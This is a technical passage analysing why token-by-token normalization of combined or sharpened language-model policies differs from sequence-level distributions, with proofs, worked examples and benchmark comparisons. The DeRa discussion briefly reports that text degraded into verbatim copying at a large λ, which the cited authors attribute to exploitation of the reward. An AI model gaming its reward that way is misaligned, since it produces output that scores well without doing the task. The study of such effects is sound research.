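The identity p = q · ρ/Z implies that the token-level product is exact if and only if the accumulated normalizer ρ is the same for every response the specialists can produce. Equivalently, all candidate next tokens at each prefix must lead to the same continuation mass.

The two distributions can agree even when the local normalizers differ from prefix to prefix. Suppose the specialists disagree at the second token after one opening and at the third token after another, and each disagreement gives a normalizer of 0.6. The 0.6 occurs at different positions, but ρ is 0.6 for every response, so the distributions are the same.

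### Cases of exact agreement

Identical specialists are the simplest case. If the weights sum to one, the weighted product equals the specialists' shared distribution, so every local normalizer and ρ equal 1. They also equal 1 when one specialist has all the weight.

The decoder also chooses correctly whenever every candidate token ends the response, because nothing follows the token and so M(hv) = 1 for every candidate. A multiple-choice test with one-letter answers therefore cannot reveal the bias, no matter how different the specialists' probabilities for each letter are.

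Specialists may also differ only at the first token. One may be more likely to open with "Yes" and the other with "No", for example, while their distributions over later tokens match after either opening. All normalizers after the first are then 1, and ρ equals z(x) for every response.

Finally, suppose that every response has the same length and that each specialist's next-token distribution depends on the position but not on the earlier tokens. The local normalizer at position t is then a constant zₜ, and ρ is the product z₁ · z₂ · … · z_T for every response.

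The fixed length is essential in this last case. If responses can stop early, a short response has fewer normalizers and therefore a larger ρ than a long one. Variable length prevents the token-level product from being exact in nearly all cases. Suppose that the weights are positive and that the specialists can end the response immediately. The empty response has ρ = z(x), while any other response has ρ = z(x) times later normalizers, none of which exceeds 1. For ρ to be constant, all of these later normalizers must equal 1, so the specialists must agree at every prefix after the first token. A softmax always gives the end-of-sequence token some probability. Unless the decoder blocks that token at the start, the token-level product is therefore inexact for specialists that still differ after the first token.

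### Rewards that add up over tokens

The shortcut can fail even if each reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens, as a small variation on the four-response example shows. The reference model begins with 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. After 0 it always writes a full stop, and after 1 it writes + or − with equal probability. The first reward gives ln 3 points for a +, −ln 3 for a − and nothing for any other token. The second reward is the negative of the first, and β = 1.

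Each reward is now a sum of token scores. After a first token of 1, the reference model's average of exp(reward) is (3 + 1/3)/2 = 5/3 under either objective. After a first token of 0, it is 1. Both specialists therefore begin with 1 with probability 5/8, and after that 1 they give probability 0.9 to opposite endings, as before. The combined reward is zero for every response, so the mixture is the reference model and begins with 1 with probability 1/2, whereas the token-level product does so with probability 5/8.

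Additive rewards alone do not make the token-level product exact, because the reference model determines which tokens can follow. A first token that earns no reward itself may lead to tokens that the two rewards score differently. Additive rewards are enough if the reference model also picks each token independently of the others and all responses have the same length, because the specialists then pick their tokens independently too.

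If token scores may depend on the prefix, additivity places no restriction on the score of a complete response. Any such score can be written as a sum over tokens by assigning all of it to the last token and zero to the others.

### Small disagreements

When exact agreement fails, the size of the error depends on how far the specialists' continuations diverge. For specialists that stay close to their reference model, a second-order expansion shows what matters. Let E and Var stand for the mean and variance over completions of h that the reference model generates. The soft value then expands as

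V(h)/β = log E[exp(r/β)] ≈ E[r]/β + Var[r]/(2β²)

Substitute this into the earlier identity β log M(h) = V_w(h) − Σᵢ wᵢVᵢ(h). The means cancel, because the mean of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the means. The variances do not, and they leave

log M(h) ≈ −(1/(2β²)) · Σᵢ wᵢ Var[rᵢ − r_w]

With two specialists, r₁ − r_w is (1 − w)(r₁ − r₂) and r₂ − r_w is −w(r₁ − r₂), so the sum simplifies to

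log M(h) ≈ −(w(1 − w)/(2β²)) · Var[r₁ − r₂]

In the four-response example, when the first token is 1, the difference between the rewards is ln 9 or −ln 9. The formula gives about −0.60, while the true value is ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51. The approximation is rough here, as expected when the specialists give 90 percent probability to opposite endings.

The formula depends on the reward difference only through its variance, so if one reward exceeds the other by the same amount on every completion, the continuation mass stays at 1. The error at a given prefix depends on how this variance differs across candidate tokens. For a risky request, one opening might lead to refusals that all score much alike, while another leads to detailed answers that a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward rank in opposite orders. The token-level product will then choose the second opening too often. The effect on log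 M is largest at equal weights, which maximize w(1 − w), and halving β quadruples it.

The same expansion works for a single token. For two specialists it gives

log z(h) ≈ −(w(1 − w)/2) · Var[ log π₁(v | h) − log π₂(v | h) ]

with the variance taken over next tokens v. Kurennoy and colleagues build a theorem on this. They start from a common policy π₀ and define specialists πᵢ(v | h) ∝ π₀(v | h) · exp(δ · aᵢ(v, h)), where the functions aᵢ stay fixed and the number δ controls how far apart the specialists are. At δ = 0 the specialists are identical. Each log z(h) is then proportional to δ², up to smaller terms, and adding them up along a response y gives

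log ρ(y) ≈ −(δ²/2) · D(y)

Here D(y) is the sum, over the positions of the response, of the weighted variance of the aᵢ around their average. The remaining step is the formula KL(q ‖ p) = log E_q[ρ] − E_q[log ρ]. For small fluctuations, this difference is half the variance of log ρ, so

KL(q ‖ p) ≈ (δ⁴/8) · Var[D]

where the variance runs over responses from the common policy. The fourth power comes from squaring twice: disagreement is quadratic in the separation, and the KL divergence is quadratic in the fluctuations of disagreement. The divergence between the specialists themselves is only quadratic in δ. If the specialists move half as far apart, their divergence from each other falls to about a quarter, and the decoder's error falls to about a sixteenth.

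One of the paper's constructions allows an exact check of the predicted error. Two equally weighted specialists each choose 0 or 1 as the first token with equal probability. After 0, both choose + or − with equal probability. After 1, one specialist chooses + and − with probabilities proportional to exp(δ) and exp(−δ), and the other has these probabilities swapped. D is 1 when the first token is 1 and 0 otherwise, so Var[D] is 1/4 and the predicted error is δ⁴/32.

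| δ | Preferred ending after 1 | KL between specialists | KL(q ‖ p), exact | δ⁴/32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 0.061 | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.231 | 0.00180 | 0.00195 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.762 | 0.0233 | 0.0313 |

If D is the same for every response, the fourth-power term vanishes, but higher powers of δ can still leave a small error. The theorem's expansion also holds only for a fixed set of possible responses. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that its remainder is not uniform in length, so a δ small enough for the formula to work on a ten-token answer may be too large for a thousand-token one.

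### An error that is nearly total

When the specialists disagree strongly, the token-level product can be almost completely wrong with only two tokens. Kurennoy and colleagues use a family of examples in which both specialists agree on the first token and may disagree on the second. Suppose both give branch A a probability of 1 percent and branch B 99 percent. After A, both split the probability evenly between two endings. After B, they prefer opposite endings, and each gives its preferred ending all but one hundred-millionth of the probability.

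The continuation mass after A is 1. After B, each ending has a weighted product of about √(10⁻⁸) = 0.0001, so the continuation mass is 0.0002. The mixture therefore gives A the probability

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.98

The token-level product leaves A at 1 percent. The total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same set of responses, is 0.97 out of a possible 1. The KL divergence is about 3.8 nats. If the probability of A and the continuation mass after B both shrink further, the second much faster than the first, the total variation distance approaches 1 and the KL divergence grows without limit.

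Raising one model's probabilities to a power token by token can cause a similarly large error. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that sharpening the distribution over complete responses and sharpening each next-token distribution can give almost disjoint results, even for two-token responses. In their example, the first token is either a rarer one with a single completion or a more common one whose probability is spread over many completions. If the more common token is 10 times as likely but has 10,000 equally likely completions, squaring the probabilities token by token gives the rarer token about 1 percent. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses gives it about 99 percent, because each response that starts with the more common token is very improbable.

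How strong must a conflict be to cause this much damage? For two equally weighted specialists that are exact optima, there is a simple limit. Suppose that the two rewards never differ by more than R on any response, and write f = exp(r₁/β) and g = exp(r₂/β) for a given completion. The ratio f/g lies between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β), which implies f + g ≤ 2 cosh(R/(2β)) · √(fg), where cosh(u) is the average of exp(u) and exp(−u). Average both sides over the reference model's completions. The left side is then at least 2√(E[f] · E[g]), and dividing gives

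M(h) = E[√(fg)] / √(E[f] · E[g]) ≥ 1/cosh(R/(2β))

In the four-response example, R is ln 9, and the continuation mass after a first token of 1 equals the limit of 0.6. A mass of 0.0002 requires R to be at least 18.4β. Liu and colleagues trained models at β = 0.1, where 18.4β is a reward difference of only 1.84 points. The size of that difference depends on the scale of the reward, and a trained network may have much less extreme probabilities than the exact optimum. Still, an ordinary penalty strength does not by itself rule out large errors.

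The decoder's records also give an upper bound on the error. Since Z(x) is at most 1, KL(q ‖ p) is at most the average over sampled responses of −log ρ, the total disagreement along a response. This bound can far exceed the actual error. In the four-response example it is 0.32 nats, ten times the error, because it includes all disagreement and not just the part that varies between responses.

### Longer responses

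Small errors can accumulate. Kurennoy and colleagues string together N independent copies of the four-response example, so that a response consists of N two-token blocks. The specialists remain exact optima, for rewards that add up over the blocks. Both the mixture and the token-level product treat the blocks independently, and KL divergences of independent parts add. A block contributes 0.0316 nats to KL(q ‖ p), so 100 blocks give about 3.2 nats. (In the opposite direction, which the paper uses, a block contributes 0.0323 nats and the total is about the same.)

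At N = 100, on average 62.5 percent of the token-level product's blocks begin with 1, compared with 50 percent of the mixture's. This share varies randomly by about 5 percentage points in either case, so the two distributions now overlap little, and their total variation distance is roughly 0.8. But each block is no worse than at N = 1, so a score that averages over blocks would shift by the same amount. A large KL divergence between distributions over long responses can therefore accompany a modest change in average quality.

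The growth is slow if the specialists are close. In the table's example with δ = 0.25, it takes more than 8,000 blocks to accumulate one nat. With δ = 1, about 43 blocks are enough.

In real text, disagreements at different positions need not be independent. For small disagreements, the error is half the variance of log ρ. Since log ρ is a sum over positions, its variance depends on how the terms covary. If the terms are independent, the variance grows in proportion to length. But an early choice may determine how much the specialists disagree throughout the rest of the text, as when one opening leads to an uncontroversial answer and another to pages of disputed advice. The variance can then grow with the square of the length for a while. If no local normalizer falls below some fixed positive value, this growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the error never exceeds the total disagreement,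 which then grows at most in proportion to length. If the specialists disagree only in the first sentence, further length adds no error.

Because the continuation mass ρ is at most 1, the token-level product gives every response at least Z(x) times its probability under the mixture, so the total variation distance between the two is at most 1 − Z(x). For two equally weighted exact optima, this distance is at most 1 − 1/cosh(R/(2β)), regardless of response length. The block example has no such length-independent bound because its reward differences grow with N. A reward model that scores each response once, on a bounded scale, does not allow such growth.

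This reassurance is weaker when the specialists are imperfect. The relevant reward difference is then the implicit one, which equals β log(π₁(y | x)/π₂(y | x)) up to a constant. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so if training has left small differences in style at every position, its range can keep growing with length even though the developer's explicit reward is bounded.

### Weights outside the range 0 to 1

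When DeRa halves the KL penalty (λ = 2), the token-level product gives too little probability, not too much, to openings after which the two models diverge. The same reversal occurs at every λ above 1, where the reference model has the negative weight 1 − λ. The continuation mass for the aligned model π_β and the reference model is

M(h) = Σ_c π_ref(c | h) · ( π_β(c | h)/π_ref(c | h) )^λ

This is the average, under the reference model, of a ratio raised to the power λ. The ratio itself averages 1. For λ > 1 the power function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the powers is at least 1^λ = 1. The same argument over single tokens gives z(h) ≥ 1.

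The variance formula gives the same sign. The reference model is the optimum for a reward of zero, so r₁ − r₂ is just the reward r, and setting w = λ yields

log M(h) ≈ (λ(λ − 1)/(2β²)) · Var[r]

The factor λ(λ − 1)/2 is −1/8 at λ = 1/2, 1 at λ = 2 and 45 at λ = 10. The second-order formula is unreliable at such large values, but a small example allows exact calculation. In this example, the reference model chooses A or B with equal probability. A has one ending, with a reward of ln 2. B has two equally likely endings, with rewards of ln 3 and 0. With β = 1, the average of exp(reward) is 2 after either opening, so the aligned model also chooses A and B with equal probability. Averaging the logits therefore leaves each first token at 50 percent for every λ.

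| λ | Effective penalty β/λ | Continuation mass after B | Mixture's probability of B | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.97 | 49% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 56% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 3.81 | 79% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 28.8 | 97% | 50% |

Opening B can lead to either the best ending or the worst. Under a weak penalty, the optimal policy begins with B and then chooses the best ending. The token-level product also chooses the best ending after B, but it does not begin with B more often, because the aligned model favored neither opening at the original penalty.

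Liu and colleagues tested this range in a summarization task, running DeRa with λ up to 10 and comparing it with models retrained at the corresponding penalties. A larger language model judged 1,000 pairs of summaries at a time. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models stayed close even for λ above 1. But win rates are a coarse measure, because two distributions over summaries can differ considerably and still have the same win rate.

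DeRa's text deteriorated at very large λ. Words ran together in a chat example with λ = 10, and when the task was to rewrite arguments as natural prose, λ = 5 produced verbatim copying and stray characters. Liu and colleagues attribute the copying to exploitation of the reward. The exact mixture would risk the same problem, since λ = 5 cuts the penalty to a fifth. Multiplying logit differences by a large λ also magnifies any error in the trained models. The examples therefore cannot show how much of the damage comes from normalizing at every token.

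Shi and colleagues used negative weights to reverse an objective. As they moved the weights on a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist from (1, 0) to (5, −4), the harmlessness score fell steadily from −8.26 to −14.88, as intended. The helpfulness score rose from 7.28 to 8.68 at (4, −3), then fell to 7.49. These scores come from decoding that seeks a single best response, so they do not measure the sampling bias.

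The reversal result applies only to two models. With three or more, weights that sum to one can include several positive values and some negative ones. The normalizers can then be above or below 1, so the direction of the bias can change from one prefix to the next.

### Choosing the best response instead of sampling

Developers who want one good response often search for the most probable one instead of sampling, as MOD does. This search doesn't require Z(x), but the best next token still depends on its possible continuations, which greedy search doesn't take into account.

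In the near-total-error example, greedy search begins with B, whose weighted product is 0.99 against 0.01 for A. But each complete response that begins with B has a weighted product of 0.99 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0001, while each response that begins with A has 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Greedy search therefore misses responses that score about 50 times as high. Renormalizing does not change which tokens greedy search picks.

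Renormalizing matters in beam search because a beam compares partial responses with different histories. The search can rank them by their weighted products G(h | x) or by their probabilities under the token-level product, which are the weighted products divided by the local normalizers so far. In the example, a beam of width four holds all four responses, so it prunes nothing. Ranking by weighted products returns a response that begins with A. Ranking by renormalized scores returns one that begins with B, because each response that begins with B has probability 0.495 and each that begins with A has 0.005. With renormalized scores, a wider beam makes the search better at finding the most probable response under the token-level product, which is the wrong distribution.

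Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, describe a related problem in training single models for use with beam search. If the scores after each partial response must sum to one, the successors of a bad partial response share its full probability and compete with the successors of a better one. Without this constraint, training can give all successors of a bad partial response low scores. Goyal and colleagues found that models without the constraint did better when search was inexact. A weighted product can similarly give all successors low scores without any training, since its values after a conflict sum to less than one, but renormalizing removes this ability.

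The correct procedure for a weighted product is to normalize each specialist's next-token distribution separately, average the log-probabilities using the mixing weights, and add up the averages along the response without normalizing again. Raw logits can't replace the log-probabilities because they contain an arbitrary constant that can change from prefix to prefix, which distorts comparisons between prefixes. Goyal and colleagues tested one translation model using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Beam search scored 27.62 with normalized scores and 4.30 with the same network's scores before normalization.

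### Why the exact rule is hard to compute

A large response space alone does not prove that exact decoding is hard, since algorithms can often sum over exponentially many items efficiently. If every specialist's predictions depended only on the last k tokens, the continuation mass would depend only on those tokens and the number of positions left. A decoder could then compute it position by position, working backwards from the end. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, note that such bounded-state models allow exact conditioning by this kind of recursion, while general autoregressive models, whose predictions may depend on the entire prefix, do not.

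The proof uses a model that writes m random bits, which serve as true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula. If the values satisfy the formula, the response ends there. Otherwise the model writes one more token before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because it is easy to check whether given values satisfy a formula. But the total probability of responses that stop right after the bits equals the fraction of all possible assignments of values that satisfy the formula. Computing such sums exactly is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

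Pachet and Roy study one model under a constraint, but the device carries over to two specialists with equal weights. Let both write m random bits. If the bits satisfy the formula, the specialists agree on the final token. If not, one gives 0.9 to + and the other gives 0.9 to −. With s for the share of satisfying assignments, the normalizer is

Z(x) = s + 0.6 · (1 − s)

An algorithm that computes Z(x) exactly could be used to count the satisfying assignments. The mixture's next-token probabilities are just as hard to compute, because multiplying them along a single response gives p(y | x), and Z(x) = G(y | x)/p(y | x).

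Z(x) is easy to approximate in this instance because it lies between 0.6 and 1, so averaging ρ over samples estimates it well. Approximation becomes hard if the conflict is severe enough. Suppose the continuation mass after non-satisfying bits is 4⁻ᵐ instead of 0.6. There are at most 2ᵐ such assignments, so together they have at most 2⁻ᵐ times the weight of one satisfying assignment. If a satisfying assignment exists, even an approximate sampler for the mixture will usually produce one, so a fast sampler would solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast algorithm. By the earlier limit on continuation mass, this construction needs reward differences of roughly 2.8βm, so the conflict must grow with the length of the response. If the conflict stays bounded, accepting samples from the token-level product with probability ρ gives exact draws from the mixture, each after at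 most cosh(R/(2β)) attempts on average.

Finding the best response is hard even when the specialists don't conflict. Pachet and Roy prove that it is NP-hard for a general autoregressive model, and *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) proves the same for models whose logits are linear functions of fixed features, by a reduction from a problem about dividing graphs. When the specialists are identical, their mixture is that same model, so finding its best response is also NP-hard.

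Training a new network does not always solve the problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) considers an efficient model whose responses must pass an efficient yes-or-no test. Unless P = NP, in some cases no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the responses that pass, let alone with the right probabilities. These results are all worst-case, built on formulas and graphs, so they don't establish how hard the problem is for specialists trained on ordinary preferences.

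Complete responses can be easy to sample even when the next-token rule is hard to compute. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the task of writing a random number followed by its prime factors. A program that can plan the whole output can pick the primes first and multiply them, but one that writes from left to right, with no memory except the text so far, must write the number and then factor it.

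## Evidence from a single model: temperature, truncation and grammar masks

Researchers have studied per-token normalization more closely in single models than in mixtures. A decoder can raise one model's probabilities to a power, discard unlikely tokens, or forbid tokens that break a required format. In each case, it changes the next-token probabilities and renormalizes at every prefix, though in principle it could apply the same change to the probabilities of complete responses and normalize once.

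The algebra for specialists also applies to these cases once G is redefined. For a power, G(v | h) is π(v | h)^α. For a filter, G(v | h) is π(v | h) if the filter allows v and 0 otherwise. The identity p = q · ρ/Z, the exact next-token rule and the formula KL(q ‖ p) = log E_q[ρ] − E_q[log ρ] still hold, because they only require G to multiply across the tokens of a response.

However, a continuation mass M below 1 means something different in each case. For specialists with positive weights that sum to one, it means that their continuations differ. With a power above 1, M falls below 1 whenever the rest of the response is uncertain, and with a filter, whenever the unfiltered model might break the rule. For example, if four identical specialists each have a weight of 1, their weights sum to 4 and their product is π⁴, so normalizing it token by token generally gives the wrong distribution even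 though the specialists agree.

### Sharpening token by token

Decoding at temperature τ divides the logits by τ, which raises the next-token probabilities to the power α = 1/τ before normalization. A temperature of 0.25, for example, raises them to the fourth power. The sequence-level counterpart is the power distribution, which is proportional to π(y | x)^α. Both favor responses that are already probable, and they are easy to confuse.

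*Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a two-token example to show how low-temperature sampling differs from sampling from the power distribution. The response "ab" has a relative weight of 0.40, while "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, so the first token has a weight of 0.40 for "a" and 0.50 for "b". Low-temperature sampling that squares these token weights gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and 0.50² = 0.25 for "b", so the decoder begins with "b" 61 percent of the time. Squaring the weights of complete responses gives 0.40² = 0.16 for "a" and 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 for "b", so the response begins with "a" 56 percent of the time. The results differ because low temperature sums the weights of the possible completions before raising the total to a power, whereas the power distribution raises each weight to the power before summing.

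Tomihari and Sato (2026) give the exact size of the discrepancy in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*. Their result uses the Rényi entropy of the continuations after a token v,

H_α(v) = log( Σ_c π(c | hv)^α ) / (1 − α)

This measures how widely the model spreads its probability. It is zero if only one continuation is possible and log N if there are N equally likely ones. For any two candidate tokens a and b,

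(odds of a against b, power distribution) / (odds of a against b, low temperature) = exp( −(α − 1) · (H_α(a) − H_α(b)) )

To prove this, we split the powered probability of a response into factors for the prefix, the next token and the continuation. The prefix factor cancels, and low-temperature sampling already includes the token factor, so only the sum over continuations remains. This sum is the continuation mass, which equals exp(−(α − 1) · H_α) by the definition of H_α. Rényi entropy therefore has the same role for one sharpened model as Rényi divergence has for two specialists.

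In the example from Karan and Du, the entropy is 0 after a and ln 2 after b, so the odds differ by a factor of 2. At α = 4, an entropy difference of one nat changes the odds by a factor of e³, or about 20. Tomihari and Sato also calculated both rules exactly for an artificial model with 64 candidate tokens, each followed by 256 possible continuations. Under the power distribution, a less probable token often overtook a more probable one because the less probable token's continuations were more concentrated.

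*Scalable Power Sampling*, by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), applies the same correction as a multiplier ζ for each candidate token v. This multiplier is the continuation mass, the sum of π(c | hv)^α over continuations c. They rewrite the sum as the average of π(c | hv)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the model, which a decoder can estimate by generating a few.

In their example, a model asked for 2 + 2 opens with a plan 40 percent of the time and with a guess 60 percent of the time. It answers correctly with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing. At α = 4, low temperature cuts planning to 16.5 percent, because 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. The power distribution also weights each opening by its continuation mass, which is 0.81 after planning and 0.13 after guessing, and this raises planning to 55 percent. Ordinary sampling gives the correct answer 71 percent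 of the time, low temperature 74 percent and the power distribution 86 percent. However, the calculation doesn't take correctness into account, so the power distribution would favor guessing if guessing almost always led to the same wrong answer.

Tomihari and Sato show that the power distribution is also the optimum of the KL-regularized objective used in alignment when the reference model is π, the reward is log π(y | x) and β = 1/(α − 1). When α = 4, β = 1/3.

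### Accuracy on reasoning benchmarks

Karan and Du sampled approximately from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. Their program generates a draft at low temperature, repeatedly rewrites it from a random position onward, and accepts or rejects each rewrite with a probability chosen to bring the distribution of results closer to the power distribution. With α = 4 and ten rewriting steps per block of 192 tokens, this method generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

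Power sampling beat low temperature in all nine combinations of three small models and three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). On MATH500, it nearly matched models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Zhou and colleagues later ran the same sampler on the same models, averaging eight runs. They also tested their own version, which starts its rewrites where the model's uncertainty has just risen sharply. The table gives accuracies in percent, with low temperature before each arrow and the original power sampler after it.

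| Model | Benchmark | Karan and Du | Zhou and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues' own sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 62.8 → 70.6 | 62.3 → 67.4 | 71.9 |
| | HumanEval | 52.4 → 62.2 | 64.3 → 66.8 | 68.9 |
| | GPQA | 30.3 → 31.8 | 29.5 → 29.4 | 30.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 69.0 → 74.8 | 68.3 → 73.1 | 79.0 |
| | HumanEval | 51.2 → 57.3 | 55.8 → 59.8 | 59.9 |
| | GPQA | 35.3 → 38.9 | 33.1 → 32.4 | 34.1 |
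| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 47.8 → 50.8 | 45.3 → 49.1 | 49.7 |
| | HumanEval | 58.5 → 73.2 | 62.2 → 64.9 | 65.6 |
| | GPQA | 29.3 → 36.4 | 32.5 → 31.8 | 32.8 |

The average gain on mathematics was about five points in both papers. On HumanEval the gain shrank from about ten points to three, and on GPQA it disappeared. Zhou and colleagues used somewhat different settings, with a fifth power for HumanEval and longer responses allowed on GPQA. Still, the low-temperature score of Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval differs by 12 points between the papers, more than the gain from power sampling in either.

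Zhou and colleagues also tested two newer models and two other power samplers. Their own sampler beat low temperature in every case, by 1.5 to 6.7 points on the 2026 AIME, a high-school mathematics contest, and by at most 2.4 points on GPQA. For four of the five models, none of the other three power samplers beat low temperature on GPQA.

Extra computation does not explain all of the gain. In five of six comparisons at roughly equal token budgets, the sampler beat drawing many low-temperature responses and keeping the most likely one.

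The choice of sampler can matter as much as the choice of target. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, Ji and colleagues report 50.7 percent at low temperature, 56.7 percent with Metropolis–Hastings and 79.3 percent with their own method, which estimates ζ from sampled continuations. The last two are power samplers with essentially the same target distribution, so the 23-point gap between them cannot come from the difference between token-level and sequence-level sharpening. On GPQA, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored highest at low temperature, with 43.0 percent, compared with 36.4 percent for Ji and colleagues' method and 34.5 percent for Metropolis–Hastings.

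Tomihari and Sato found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.3 percent on MATH500 at low temperature and 71.4 percent with power sampling, but the low-temperature responses had the higher average log-probability per token (−0.061 against −0.077). So power sampling's higher score did not come from finding text with a higher average log-probability per token. The sampler also ran for only ten steps from a low-temperature draft, so it may still be some way from its target distribution.

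Two results come from models that had already been through post-training. Tomihari and Sato tested a version of Llama 3.1 trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It scored 47.0 percent on MATH500 with ordinary sampling, 47.2 at low temperature and 51.0 with power sampling. Ji and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 49.2 percent with ordinary sampling, 41.2 at low temperature and 50.2 with their method. Low temperature lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 8.0 points, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.0-point gap between the two kinds of sharpening.

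Open-ended requests are closer to what helpfulness and harmlessness specialists handle, but there is little evidence on them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests with GPT-4-turbo's, Karan and Du found power sampling ahead for both Qwen models (a win rate of 8.6 percent against 5.3 for Qwen2.5-7B) and slightly behind for Phi-3.5-mini (17.7 against 18.2).

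### When the sequence-level target hurts

Exact sampling from the power distribution would not guarantee better answers. Tomihari and Sato prove that, as α increases, the expected reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the reward and log π(y | x) under the power distribution. Sharpening therefore improves the answers to a prompt only while more probable responses also tend to be better.

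Even then, it can harm methods that combine several responses. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight ordinary responses to each problem from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They took a majority vote on the answer for mathematics and physics problems, and chose the response most representative of the group for programming tasks. They then repeated the procedure with each response weighted by π(y | x)³, the importance weight that turns samples from π into an estimate of the power distribution at α = 4.

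Weighting lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, where a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent. Taking its first response without a vote would have scored 21.5 percent.

Suppose three different lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer, each with probability 0.2, and a single line with probability 0.3 leads to a wrong one. A vote favors the correct answer by 0.6 to 0.3. Raising each probability to the fourth power puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.0081 to 0.0048. In one setting that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the average probability of a correct response rose from 43.3 to 46.4 percent. But the incorrect responses became concentrated on fewer answers, and the correct answer's average lead over the most likely wrong answer fell from 13.2 points to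 −7.2.

A fixed power also affects prompts unequally. For α near 1, Yang and colleagues show that the power distribution's KL divergence from the original model is about

((α − 1)²/2) · Var[ log π(y | x) ]

The variance differs from prompt to prompt, so a power that barely changes one answer distribution may collapse another onto a few responses.

Yang and colleagues did not test low temperature, so their results do not show that token-level sharpening would have been better. Eight samples are also too few for such extreme weights. Because the probabilities are cubed, a response that is 2 nats more probable than another gets about 400 times the weight in the vote, and responses of several hundred tokens can easily differ by more than 2 nats. The single most probable response therefore often decides the vote. When Yang and colleagues instead used bounded weights based on each response's rank,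 Nemotron's loss shrank from 18.5 points to one, which supports their view that excessive concentration caused the damage.

### Truncation

Most chat software discards improbable tokens before sampling. At each prefix, top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. Both then rescale the kept tokens' probabilities to sum to one at that prefix. The sequence-level counterpart takes the model's original probabilities for all responses made up entirely of kept tokens and divides them once by their total.

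*Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) compares rescaling probabilities at each step with rescaling once over whole sequences. In its example, a filter leaves only "a", with probability 0.1, and "the", with probability 0.3, after "The cat sat on". At the next step, the filter keeps words with a fifth of the probability after "a" and four fifths after "the". Rescaling at each step gives "a" a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25 percent. The surviving sequences have a total probability of 0.02 through "a" and 0.24 through "the", so rescaling once gives "a" 0.02/0.26, or about 8 percent.

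They define local normalization distortion as a response's probability under the locally normalized decoder divided by its probability under the globally normalized one. In this report's notation, that is q/p, which equals Z/ρ. Calculating Z takes too much computation, so they sample two responses with the decoder and divide one distortion by the other. Z cancels, and the logarithm of the result is the difference between the two values of log ρ.

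For each setting, Kempton and Burrell used Llama 2-7B to generate 1,000 pairs of 100-token continuations of the prompt "The". They tuned the settings in groups of three so that the average amount of renormalization was about equal within each group. The table gives the absolute difference in log ρ between the two continuations in a pair.

| Decoder | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 5 | 9.82 | 25.07 |
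| Temperature 0.86 | 5.97 | 15.65 |
| Nucleus, 0.65 | 4.58 | 11.32 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 3.26 | 7.92 |
| Temperature 0.95 | 2.29 | 5.83 |
| Nucleus, 0.88 | 0.95 | 2.70 |
| Top-k, k = 150 | 1.89 | 4.83 |
| Temperature 0.98 | 0.95 | 2.43 |
| Nucleus, 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.96 |

At temperature 0.86, the relative probabilities of half the pairs are off by a factor of at least e^5.97, or about 390. This temperature is milder than the 0.25 used in the reasoning experiments.

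Nucleus sampling distorts least because its normalizer varies least. The probability it keeps never falls below the threshold. Top-k keeps almost all the probability when a few tokens hold most of it and much less when it is spread over many, so ρ depends heavily on which passages a response contains. If nucleus sampling could keep exactly 95 percent of the probability at every prefix, every 100-token response would have the same ρ and the distortion would vanish.

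These differences also give a rough estimate of the KL divergence. The percentiles are close to those of a normal distribution of log ρ, for which KL(q ‖ p) is half the variance of log ρ, or about 0.55 times the square of the median in the table. For 100 tokens, this is 0.06 nats for nucleus sampling at 0.95, 0.5 nats at temperature 0.98 and about 3 nats at temperature 0.95. The estimate is unreliable for the strongest settings, where the average of ρ depends on responses too rare to appear in a sample of this size.

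Kempton and Burrell found the same pattern in five models. They expect less distortion in models that are more certain of their next token.

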